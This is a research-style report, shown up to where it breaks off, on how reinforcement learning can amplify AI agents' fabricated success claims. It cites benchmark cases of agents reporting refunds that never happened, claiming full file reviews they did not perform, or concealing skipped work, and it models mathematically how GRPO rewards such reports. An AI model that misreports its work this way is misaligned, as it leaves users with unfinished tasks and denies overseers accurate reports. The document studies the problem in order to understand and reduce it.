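# Why reinforcement learning needs a model to make false success claims before it can reinforce them

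## What a fabricated success claim is and how training can reward it

Many language models now work as agents that call tools, edit files and change records for a user, then report what they did. Sometimes that report is false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline customer-service agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the card, when the airline's database has no record of a refund. The case comes from tau2-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks whether the database ends up in the state the task called for. A real airline might not run such a check, in which case the customer would discover the missing refund from a bank statement.

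Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an update makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The update uses only the model's own attempts. A habit of reporting work that never happened therefore seems to have to start from false reports the model already makes occasionally. If so, anyone hoping to predict or prevent the habit should look for those early reports. How far this reasoning holds depends partly on what counts as a false report and why a grader would score one highly.

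### What counts

A model makes a fabricated success claim when it reports finished or successful work, but the record of its actions or the state of the environment contradicts the report. The term does not imply intent to deceive. The refund message qualifies because the database contradicts it. A claim to have read every file in a folder qualifies if the log shows that the agent never opened some of them.

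An honest failure report is a final message that admits the agent did not complete the task, or completed only part of it. If an agent cannot issue the refund and tells the customer so, it has done no more of the job than the agent in Advani's example, but the customer knows to call back. Some messages fall between an honest failure report and a fabricated success claim. For example, a review might list ten problems without mentioning the forty files the agent didn't read. It makes no false statement about those files, but most readers will assume the agent read everything.

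A fabricated success claim differs from an error about the world, such as a wrong treaty date, which takes outside knowledge to detect. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) make this distinction by checking an agent's claims against its own tool records. Those records are already in the agent's context when it writes the report, so it has everything it needs to report truthfully. Their criterion is slightly narrower than the definition above, which also covers a case where the tool returned a confirmation but the database never changed.

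Fabricating a success claim differs from reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. In the usual example, a model that cannot write a working function writes one that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The tests do pass, so a closing message saying so is accurate even though the program is worthless. The refund agent, by contrast, wrote no exploit. The two behaviours overlap when a false report fools the grader, which makes the report itself the exploit, or when an agent cheats and then describes the result as genuine. Most controlled experiments on how reinforcement learning spreads bad behaviour study exploit code, so they apply to false reports only by analogy.

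False reports also arise in different ways. An agent may be mistaken because it misread a long log with one failure among hundreds of passing tests, or it may report without checking. Advani found reasoning traces in which Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview argued that the requested action should have succeeded but never checked whether it had. Smyth and colleagues saw something similar when they asked a model to sign off a mathematical proof with a faulty step. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the step in its correct form and claimed to have checked every line, although the faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification.

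Other reports are knowingly false. These come closest to what OpenAI, in joint work with the evaluation group Apollo Research, calls covert actions: "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". But it is hard to establish from a transcript what a model knew. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes an agent that ran a set-up script, received error messages and told him the task was done. When he asked about it, the agent readily acknowledged that the script had failed. The exchange shows that the information was available to the model, but it is much less clear whether it influenced the original message.

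A false success claim can come from confusion, carelessness or intent to deceive, but the cause matters less than one might expect to how training spreads such claims. A grader that reads the claim gives it the same score in each case, and the update then makes the claim more likely. This report therefore focuses on the output rather than its cause.

### How a grader comes to prefer the false report

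A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over possible outputs given an input. Its support is the set of outputs whose probability is above zero or, in practice, more than negligible. The sampling temperature is a number that flattens (above 1) or sharpens (below 1) the distribution from which each token is drawn. A base model has only been pretrained. Developers usually fine-tune it before reinforcement learning begins, and the model at that point is the starting policy. During reinforcement learning, the policy makes complete attempts at tasks, called rollouts, and a grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, gives each rollout a score, called the reward. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus a baseline,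 usually the average reward of other attempts at the same task. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, compares several rollouts of one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Many training runs add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy's output distribution from moving away from that of a reference model, usually the starting policy.

Suppose that the airline's refund tool is broken and the grader sees only the closing message. None of eight rollouts produces a refund. Six admit this, and two report that the money was sent. The grader gives the two confident false reports a score of 1 and the six admissions 0. Because the false reports score well above the group's average of 0.25, GRPO makes them more likely. A grader that checked the database would have given all eight 0, which removes the incentive for false reports but does not encourage honest ones.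 Halstead and Westover make a related argument about deliberative alignment, an OpenAI training method in which the reward model cannot see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They claim that a model willing to lie about its reasoning will earn more reward under this method than one that never does. Neither argument shows how strong the incentive is in a real training run.

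### How common the claims are in current models

The most direct measurement comes from OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues built to catch agents misreporting how much work they did. It has five scenarios, including a security audit of a billing service and the vetting of a collection of mathematical proofs. In each, the agent is prompted to review a corpus of at least a hundred files and explain how it scoped its review. The work is long but feasible, since nothing is broken or missing and the files fit into every tested model's context window. The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their makers' command-line tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code, with 20 runs per model and scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the scenarios, which left 1,140 runs.

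A program used the tool output to determine which files each agent had touched, counting a file if even one line unique to it appeared. Even by this lenient criterion, 67.9 percent of the runs missed at least one file. A language model acting as judge then compared the final report with the list of untouched files. Of the incomplete runs, 80.4 percent were misleading, ranging from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

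That headline figure combines two behaviours. In 52.8 percent of incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review, which is a fabricated success claim in the sense used here. In another 27.5 percent, it did not mention the gap. The split varies considerably between models. All of Claude Opus 5's misleading reports were explicit claims, while Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed full coverage in only a tenth of its incomplete runs and left the gap unmentioned in about two thirds. The two behaviours may affect a user in much the same way, but they are separate for a study of which sentences training reinforces, and the relevant figure for that is 52.8 percent.

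The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of them, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had touched every file, so the false claims did conceal real omissions. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required or forbade the use of subagents, which are helper agents that can take on part of the main agent's work. Requiring subagents cut explicit false claims from 34.5 to 16.3 percent of all runs, mostly because more reviews were complete. Among the reviews that stayed incomplete, however, the misleading share rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent, so the reports had not become more candid.

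These rates should not be read as typical of agent work. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to stress thorough review, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus, which may put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage.

Advani studied tasks that were not designed to elicit false reports. He examined the 1,730 failures among 9,876 published tau2-bench attempts by eight model families. He sorted them by pattern-matching on the closing message, which gave 616 false successes (35.6 percent), 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Human readers agreed with the labels 91.5 percent of the time on a sample of 200. The honest category is broader than the one defined above because it includes messages that hand the customer to a human or ask whether to proceed. The share of failures that were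 false successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, so the ability to reason explicitly is evidently not enough to prevent false success claims.

False successes made up a little under half of all failures in the airline and retail tasks, but 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated customer can independently check the state of the device. Advani treats this as an observation and does not conclude that agents make fewer false claims to someone who can check, because tau2-bench has only one domain of this type and it supplied just 15 cases.

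The second part of Advani's study uses AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps such as email, payments and music. The agent writes "success" or "fail" into a status field, and unit tests independently check what changed, so no one has to interpret prose. Of 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, the agent reported "success" in 1,425, or 75.8 percent. This figure comes from old models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder) and only two of the four agent designs. Advani excluded the other two because they write "success" whenever they finish, whatever the outcome, so their status doesn't show how the agent judged its own work.

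In the same study, Advani asked five language models, each with five different prompts, whether the agent in a tau2-bench transcript had completed its task and how confident they were. False successes and honest failures are both failures, so an accurate judge would rate them about equally. But when a false success was paired at random with an honest failure, the honest one received the worse rating in roughly 70 to 82 percent of pairs, even though most of the judges could see the tool results. The preference persisted when the prompt left out the closing message, which suggests that confident wording cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps a hand-off to a human also leaves traces in the rest of the transcript. None of these judges was used to train a model, but a developer who used one to assign reward would favor false reports over honest ones most of the time.

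False success claims appear less common in ordinary use, where severe overselling turned up in just under 2 percent of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. "Severe" means that the misstatement was blatant, such as an invented test result, or concerned something consequential, such as unreviewed code going live. The count leaves out lesser cases and probably misses many omissions, which are hard to prove from a transcript. It is also a share of all sessions, including the many in which the work went well and there was nothing to misreport. As a share of all attempts, Advani's 616 false successes come to about 6 percent on tau2-bench, and explicit false claims come to 36 percent on OverclaimBench. Much of the gap between 2 and 36 percent presumably reflects how often the agents fell short. Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate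 self-reporting made up 22.58 percent of the episodes of misaligned behaviour.

All of these numbers describe finished models. To tell how much reinforcement learning added, we would also need the starting rate, which is the share of the starting policy's rollouts that show a given behaviour. A model that falsely claims a full review in half of its incomplete runs may have done so just as often before reinforcement learning, or hardly ever. Comparing finished models does not help much, because they also differ in their pretraining data, fine-tuning and agent software.

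### Who blames the training, and on what evidence

Greenblatt calls the wider pattern apparent-success-seeking, in which a model tries to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives, across many kinds of task. In his experience, agents stop early and claim to have finished, play down problems in their write-ups, and present mostly simulated results as full successes. He suspects this comes from a jumble of habits that did well in training rather than a single coherent goal. He thinks the main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. Agents typically skipped difficult parts whose completion a program could not easily verify, and he tentatively guesses that training had rewarded them for leaving such parts out and not saying so.

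Greenblatt's explanation is plausible and draws on the many runs he has watched, but it is still a guess. Redwood Research published it as an account of personal experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually long and difficult projects. He notes that using the models this way probably makes the problem both more common and more visible. A learned tendency to avoid hitting the context limit may also explain some of what he saw, since Opus 4.5 often declared itself finished just before its context window ran out. However, that tendency would hardly explain why the model didn't mention that it had stopped early.

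OpenAI, which trained the models in question, acknowledges in its launch announcement *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that reasoning models pursuing high reward "may learn to lie about successfully completing a task". As evidence, it describes a test in which it removed the images from a set of questions about charts. o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. In a large set of conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic, 4.8 percent of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 2.1 percent of GPT-5's reasoning responses. The announcement doesn't identify a particular grader, and an answer about a missing chart is at best closely related to a false report about work.

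The GPT-5 system card, the safety document released with the model, gives a more specific explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI uses it to attribute o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. This is the same mechanism as in the broken refund tool example, and the diagnosis deserves considerable weight because it comes from the people who ran the training. But the explanation does not give the rate at which o3's starting policy made such claims, so it cannot show whether training increased an existing behaviour or introduced a new one.

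Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI reduced the problem by training on infeasible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. This does not settle whether reward drives false reports. GPT-5's lower figures fit that explanation, but GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, and rewarding honesty could suppress false reports whatever their cause. The three GPT-5.6 models tested on OverclaimBench came out after that intervention and still claimed a complete review in 48.4 percent of their incomplete runs.

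Smyth and colleagues also raise a possibility that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. If the training tasks were easy enough, a model might always have done the work it reported. Doing the work and claiming to have done it would then have earned the same reward. If a model had learned only to claim success, its reports would still have been true until it met a task long enough to give it a reason to skip the work. In that case, no grader would have rewarded a false report, because the model made none during training. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation, and a survey of finished models could not have shown which was right.

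## The argument that only sampled behaviour can be reinforced

A simple argument about how reinforcement learning works suggests that training cannot produce a habit of false reports unless the model makes some during training. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The training algorithm computes each update from rollouts that it has sampled from the current policy.
2. An output that the policy did not produce contributes no term to the update.
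3. A false success claim that the policy did produce gains from its own term only if it scores above the alternatives.
4. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen false success claims only if the policy makes one and the grader prefers it.

To see how far this holds, suppose the airline agent with the broken refund tool has only two possible closing messages, an honest failure report and a false claim that it has sent the money. At first, it makes the false claim in one of every thousand rollouts, so the probability of the false claim, p, starts at 0.001. The grader again gives the false claim 1 and the honest report 0.

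### From rollouts to an update

The aim of training is to raise the average reward J. This is the sum, over every possible output y, of its probability π(y) times its reward r(y). Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine π, in the direction that raises J fastest. That direction is the gradient, written ∇. The rewards do not depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities have a gradient:

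∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

The second step uses the fact that the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. It turns the sum into an average over outputs, weighted by how often the policy produces them, and a sample can estimate an average. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, give the estimate that the classic algorithm REINFORCE makes from N rollouts:

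(1/N) × [r₁ ∇log π(y₁) + r₂ ∇log π(y₂) + … ]

The first two premises cover only how the algorithm calculates an update. For each rollout, it takes the direction that would make that rollout more likely and multiplies it by the rollout's score. It sums these terms over the outputs it sampled because no computer could sum over all possible outputs.

If each rollout independently has the same probability p of containing the false refund claim, the chance that at least one of N rollouts contains it, and so supplies a term, is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.001 and a group of 16 rollouts, this is 1.6 percent. Across a thousand such groups, at least one occurrence is close to certain, and 16 are expected. If p were one in a million, a thousand groups would have only a 1.6 percent chance of containing the claim, and a million rollouts would have a 63 percent chance.

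However, because probabilities must sum to one, an update can make the false claim more likely without any false claim in the sample. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) works out this effect for a softmax, the function language models use to turn raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. When the policy samples an output with a negative advantage, the update lowers that output's logit and raises every other output's logit in proportion to that other output's current probability. Suppose the developer scores honest failure reports at −1 and false claims at 0, and subtracts no baseline. Every honest report then makes the false claim slightly more likely, even if the model has yet to make one. The increase is tiny because the push is proportional to p, the false claim's current probability, and in a real model a vast number of other possible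 messages would share it. Still, the first two premises alone do not guarantee that a behaviour must occur before training can favour it, because that also depends on how the algorithm sets its baseline.

### Why a group with identical rewards teaches nothing

GRPO closes most of this loophole through the way it calculates the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

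The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread. If all 16 rollouts honestly report the failure, every reward is 0 and so is the average, which makes every advantage 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The prompt then contributes nothing to the update except through any KL penalty. The same thing happens if all 16 falsely claim success and score 1. When every rollout for a prompt shows the same habit and earns the same reward, those rewards neither reinforce the habit further nor correct it.

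Such groups are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that they made up 44 percent of the groups of eight in a set of logged training rollouts. If only one rollout in a thousand contained a false claim, more than 98 percent of groups of 16 would contain only honest reports.

Now suppose that one of the 16 rollouts contains the false claim, and the grader rewards only that one. The average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The false claim gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about 3.9, and each of the 15 honest reports gets about −0.26. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that the positive weight is the square root of the ratio of unrewarded to rewarded rollouts in the group, here √15. The weight is the same whether or not the success was genuine, so if the grader is fooled once in a group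 of 16, the update reinforces the false claim unusually strongly.

The 16 advantages sum to zero, as they do in every GRPO group. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this in general. Suppose the grader also prefers polite admissions of failure to curt ones, so that a group without any false claim still produces an update. By the softmax rule from Yao and colleagues, each curt admission pushes the logit of the absent false claim up and each polite one pushes it down. Because the advantages sum to zero, these pushes cancel exactly and the claim's logit stays the same. Its probability can still change because the update changes the logits of the other messages. *F-GRPO* (2026) studies the case in which a group contains common correct answers but not a rare one, and rewarding the common answers shifts probability away from the rare one.

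This argument assumes that training can adjust each output's logit independently. In a real model, the outputs share parameters, so an update on one message can also change the probability of another that the model never sampled.

### What counts as a reward gap

Training can reinforce a false claim even if the grader doesn't prefer it every time. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO with a grader that makes random mistakes. It divides outputs into good and bad, then subtracts the chance that the grader rewards a bad output from the chance that it rewards a good one. If the difference is positive, training eliminates the bad outputs. If it is zero, the proportions stay the same on average, and if it is negative, the bad outputs take over. In the refund example, suppose the grader rewards 90 percent of false claims and 30 percent of honest reports. The reward gap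 in favour of the false claim, written D, is then 0.6, so the claim will spread. Advani's language-model judges would produce a gap in the same direction.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to write Python programs while they corrupted the reward by varying amounts. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative. The switch came close to zero, as predicted. The experiment supports the general mechanism, but the bad outputs were wrong programs, and the model wasn't reporting on its work.

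Whether training makes a false success claim more common depends on the other behaviours the agent samples as well as on the grader. Suppose the refund tool does work, and the agent issues the refund in 60 percent of rollouts, honestly reports failure in most of the rest, and falsely claims success in one out of a thousand. The grader can't distinguish true success messages from false ones, so it gives both a reward of 1. The false claim scores well above the group average, but its share of rollouts falls from the start because genuine refunds receive the same reward and are 600 times as common. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyse, whichever of the highest-reward behaviours is most common at the start ends up dominating.

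False claims are therefore more likely to be reinforced on impossible tasks than on easy ones, where they compete with true claims of success. On an impossible task, the only alternative is an honest report of failure. This fits the easy-task scenario from Smyth and colleagues, but it does not explain why the false claims would start later. An explanation would require that rewarding a true message on one task makes the same words more likely on another task, where they are false. The two-message model leaves out this effect.

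### How fast a rare claim grows

When the policy chooses between only two messages, the log-odds of the false claim, z = log(p/(1 − p)), describe it fully, where p is the probability of that claim. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

The average reward is pD, plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to z is Dp(1 − p), so plain gradient ascent with learning rate η moves z at the rate ηDp(1 − p). The probability itself then changes at the rate

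dp/dt = ηD p²(1 − p)²

For small p this is roughly ηDp². One factor of p appears because the false claim rarely turns up in the sample. The other appears because a given change in log-odds barely moves a probability that is close to zero. Integrating from the starting rate p to one half gives the time the false claim needs to become as common as the honest report:

T = [1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 log((1 − p)/p)] / (ηD)

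When p is small, the first term is much larger than the others, so the time scales as 1/p. A claim that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long.

GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which in this example is D√(p(1 − p)). The reward gap cancels, and the growth rate becomes

dp/dt = η [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

Integrating from p to one half gives T = 2(1 − 2p) / (η√(p(1 − p))), which is close to 2/(η√p) for small p. Rad and colleagues obtain the same equation for wrong answers that disappear under a perfect grader. Differentiating confirms the solution, since the derivative of (2p − 1)/√(p(1 − p)) is half of [p(1 − p)]^(−3/2). A claim that starts a hundred times rarer takes only about ten times as long to reach one half. Because D has dropped out, the false claim is reinforced just as fast by a grader that consistently scores it 0.1 higher as by one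 that scores it a full point higher.

The 2/√p result holds only for large groups, because it treats the standard deviation as known, whereas GRPO estimates it from the few rollouts in each group. In a group of G rollouts with k false claims, the update to z is √(k(G − k))/G times the learning rate. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* derives a more general form of this identity. If Gp is far below 1, nearly every group has k = 0 and gives no update, and almost all the others have k = 1. The average update is then about p√(G − 1) times the learning rate, so the time to take over again scales as 1/p. It is shorter than under the plain gradient by a factor of about √(G − 1), which is 3.9 for groups of 16.

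The table gives the time for the probability of the false claim to reach one half in each case. One unit of time is one update at a learning rate of 1, and D is 1.

| Starting rate | Plain gradient | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,013 | 63 | about 270 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 2,000 | about 258,000 |

The results are best compared down each column. Developers choose a different learning rate for each method, so comparing across a row is a poor guide to real training runs.

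Most of the time in the last column is spent waiting for false claims to occur. At a starting rate of one in a thousand, the first group with a false claim comes after about 63 groups on average. It adds 0.24 to the log-odds of a false claim, which raises the rate from 0.10 to about 0.13 percent, so the next should take about 49 groups. Because each occurrence shortens the wait for the next, a plot of the rate of false claims would be almost flat for most of the run and then climb steeply. At a starting rate of one in a million, the smooth curve is only an average over many hypothetical runs. In any single run, the first false claim may come early, late or not at all.

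A noisy grader also removes the square root from the takeover time. If the grader rewards 30 percent of honest reports, the rewards in a group vary even when no false claim is present, so the standard deviation no longer shrinks with p. At the 90 and 30 percent reward rates used above, takeover from a starting rate of one in a thousand takes about 775 units even in very large groups, and the time scales as 1/p again. The 2/√p law therefore holds only when groups are large and only false claims earn reward.

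Both derivations assume plain gradient ascent on a single logit, with a constant reward gap and no KL penalty. They ignore clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one batch can change a probability, and optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients. They also assume that training on other prompts has no effect on this one. The exact times are therefore not reliable forecasts. A lower starting rate still delays takeover, often in direct proportion, but without a KL penalty any rate above zero ends up close to 1 given enough updates.

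### When the starting rate decides the outcome

A KL penalty changes this. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus b times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the starting policy's. For a new false-claim probability q, the quantity to maximise is

qD − b [q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

Setting its derivative to zero gives log(q/(1 − q)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + D/b. The best policy has the starting log-odds plus D/b. Solving for the probability, and calling it p*, gives

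p* = p e^(D/b) / (1 − p + p e^(D/b))

This is the two-outcome case of a standard result. *RLVF* (2024) states the general form, in which the optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(reward/b), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

If D = 1 and b = 0.1, the odds of a false claim rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A false claim with a starting rate of 0.001 ends at about 0.96, one that starts at about 1 in 22,000 ends at 0.5, and one that starts at 0.000001 ends at about 0.02. The starting rate therefore determines where training settles as well as how long it takes, and further training would not raise the last of these claims above about 0.02.

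That protection is easily lost. With b = 0.05 instead of 0.1, the one-in-a-million claim ends at 99.8 percent. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can have a similar effect. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the policy that GRPO approaches when its KL penalty sits outside the normalised advantage. The formula has the same form as the one for p*, with the gap between the two normalised rewards in place of D. Rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most one half, so normalising increases the gap between them from 1 to at least 2. With b = 0.1, that takes the one-in-a-million claim above 99 percent.

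Mroueh's result assumes a starting probability above zero. It also assumes that each round finds the exact best policy and uses the true success probability instead of an estimate from a group of samples. A real group of 16 samples would almost never contain the one-in-a-million claim, so the large advantage the formula assigns to it would rarely affect training.

Some implementations instead subtract the KL penalty from the reward before normalising. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the standard deviation then divides both the reward and the penalty. For a single prompt and a large group, this leaves their relative weight unchanged, so training should settle at the original p*, with the rare claim at 2 percent. The placement of the penalty in the code could therefore determine whether a rare false claim stays rare, if training runs long enough to sample it.

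### Three meanings of "can only amplify"

People often summarise the argument by saying that reinforcement learning can only amplify what a model already does. This can mean that training cannot make a behaviour more likely if its probability is zero, that it cannot do so if the probability is too low for the behaviour to appear in the rollouts, or that it cannot produce a behaviour absent from the starting policy. The premises support some of these claims much more strongly than others.

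The claim about zero probability is true in the simple model. If p = 0, the growth rate is 0 under both the plain gradient and GRPO, and the KL formula also returns 0, whatever the reward gap. Rad and colleagues therefore describe zero as an absorbing state, one that training can never leave. But the claim rules out almost nothing in practice. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a softmax with finite logits gives every possible token, and so every permitted finite text, some positive probability. The refund agent therefore has a non-zero chance of making any false claim it could put into words. That chance would be exactly zero only if the sampler discarded unlikely tokens before drawing.

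The first two premises support the claim about rarity. If a model makes a particular false claim once in a million rollouts, a run of 16,000 rollouts will very probably not contain it, so no term in any update will favour it. A longer run, or one with many similar prompts, might sample the same claim and reinforce it. The third premise then determines whether sampling it matters.

Wu and colleagues tested something close to this for correct answers by comparing which questions models could solve at least once in up to 8,192 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. The training had mostly made existing successes more reliable. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its starting policy had never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting policy had solved. (The paper calls the starting policy a base model, although it had already been fine-tuned on the outputs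 of a stronger model.) On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the earlier version of the trained model got 96 percent right at the first attempt, compared with 12 percent for the starting policy, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each.

The 48 new successes are consistent with the argument. A starting policy that fails in all 8,192 attempts could still have a success rate as high as about one in 2,700, at 95 percent confidence, so a training run could come across a correct answer and reinforce it. The 175 losses do not show that rare false reports would usually disappear. A rare correct answer often competes with more common correct answers to the same question, whereas a false refund claim on an impossible task may be the only message that earns any reward. The measurements show that training can make rare outputs either easier or harder to find, but not which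 would happen to false reports.

The premises concern the policy at the time of each update, and that policy changes throughout training, so they do not show that a behaviour must be present in the starting policy. Suppose the refund agent initially makes a false success claim in one in a billion attempts. Updates on other tasks might teach it a more confident style and raise the rate to one in a thousand halfway through the run, and the grader could then start to reinforce the claim directly. Every premise would still hold, even though an extensive test of the starting policy would probably have found no false claims.

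Tests of ordinary size cannot show that the starting policy never makes false claims. A developer who examined 3,000 rollouts from it and found no false claims could conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate was below about one in a thousand. In the example above, with groups of 16, a rate of one in a thousand is high enough for the claim to take over in a few hundred units of training. The argument does support the narrower conclusion that a false claim must occur at some point during training before its own reward can reinforce it.

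### The cost of finding a rare output

The word "amplify" also leaves open whether a better algorithm could find rare outputs without relying on chance. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) addresses this question in general terms. It focuses on useful discoveries, such as new proofs a model would almost never write by chance, but the same mathematics applies when the rewarded output is a false report.

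In Foster and colleagues' framework, a learning algorithm can obtain outputs only by sampling them, and can obtain an output's reward only after sampling that output. They count samples and reward requests separately, because sampling takes computation while a reward may require an expensive human judgement. The central quantity is the coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio, across outputs, of an output's probability under the best policy with a KL penalty to its probability under the starting policy. (They call the starting policy the base model, even if it has been through supervised fine-tuning.) Informally, the coefficient is the number of samples it takes for the starting policy to produce a high-reward output by chance.

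In the refund example with D = 1 and b = 0.1, the best policy raises the probability of the false claim from 0.001 to 0.957, so the coefficient is about 957. This is close to the thousand rollouts expected until the claim first occurs. For the one-in-a-million claim, the coefficient is about 998,000 with the weaker penalty of b = 0.05. With the stronger penalty of b = 0.1, it is only about 21,500, because the best policy makes that claim just 2 percent of the time.

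Foster and colleagues prove that, for some problems, any algorithm must either check the rewards of a sizeable share of all possible outputs or draw a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to the coverage coefficient, up to limits set by the KL penalty and the complexity of the model. The proof uses a single hidden output that earns a high reward and that the starting policy almost never produces. The algorithm can sample from the starting policy until the output appears, or search other settings of the model's parameters until it finds one that produces the output often. The second method takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions to search.

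A learner with poor coverage does not necessarily need many reward queries. Foster and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm, XPO, that seeks out informative outputs and needs a number of reward queries that does not depend on coverage, but nobody knows how to carry out its calculations efficiently. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, also keeps reward queries low by drawing a great many samples from the starting policy and sending only the informative ones to the grader. The number of samples it needs still grows with the coverage coefficient, as it must under the lower bound.

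This bound strengthens the claim about rarity for false reports, because it shows that a limited number of samples can hold back even a cleverly designed algorithm, and GRPO makes no special effort to look for unusual outputs. But the bound describes the worst case, and false success claims may not be among the rewarded outputs that are this hard to find. The theory also assumes a simplified model in which outputs share a limited set of features, so that rewards for some outputs carry information about others. The hidden output in the proof is hard to find because the search space has so many dimensions, whereas a false refund message has nearly the same wording as the true ones the agent writes whenever the tool works.

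Another result in the same paper suggests that the probability of a whole message may overstate how hard it is to reach. If the false claim requires three unusual choices in a row, each with a probability of one in ten, the complete message has a probability of one in a thousand. An algorithm that could return to a partly written message and try different continuations would have a one-in-ten chance at each step. Foster and colleagues prove that, under an additional assumption about the best policy, this kind of exploration can depend on the coverage of single steps instead of whole outputs. Standard GRPO doesn't get this benefit because it draws complete rollouts and gives each one a single score.

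## Where the first false success claims come from

A model can make false success claims in only a few of its rollouts but in many of its failures. Suppose the airline agent fails at 20 percent of its tasks and falsely claims success in 45 percent of those failures. Then 9 percent of all its rollouts (0.20 × 0.45) contain a false success claim. If its developers cut the failure rate to 2 percent and change nothing else, that share drops to 0.9 percent, but a customer whose refund fails is just as likely to be told that it went through.

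These numbers are close to real ones. In the airline tasks that Advani studied, agents failed 393 of 1,797 attempts and falsely claimed success in 45 percent of those failures, or just under 10 percent of all attempts. Models can also rank differently depending on whether the rate is measured across all attempts or only failures. On OverclaimBench, Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 48. But Fable 5 left fewer reviews incomplete, so its rate among incomplete reviews was higher, at 74 percent compared with 64 percent for Sonnet 5.

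The probability of a false claim given failure matters more for training than the overall rate of false claims, because GRPO compares rollouts of the same prompt. If the agent's failures are spread evenly over all prompts, a group of 16 rollouts contains between one and two false claims on average, alongside about 13 genuine successes that earn the same reward. If the agent instead always fails on one prompt in five and never on the others, a group for the impossible prompt contains about seven false claims, nine other failures and no genuine successes. The overall rate is 9 percent in both cases, but the starting rate on the impossible prompt is 0.45. If the other nine rollouts are honest failure reports, the plain-gradient formula gives 0.8 units of time for that rate to reach one half, compared with 1,013 from a starting rate of one in a thousand.

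Pretraining, fine-tuning on demonstrations and preference training could each help explain why this probability would be high before reinforcement learning has rewarded any false claim, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Pretraining on write-ups of finished work

A base model learns to predict text, and people mostly write up work that they have finished. A commit message, the note a programmer attaches to a saved change, usually says that something now works. Tutorials end with a running program, and people on forums mostly reply to questions when they have an answer. People who give up often write nothing. A model trained on such text could learn that a record of work normally ends with a statement that the work is done. This mechanism is only plausible, because it is inferred from the general character of the text and not from measurements of what models learn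 from it.

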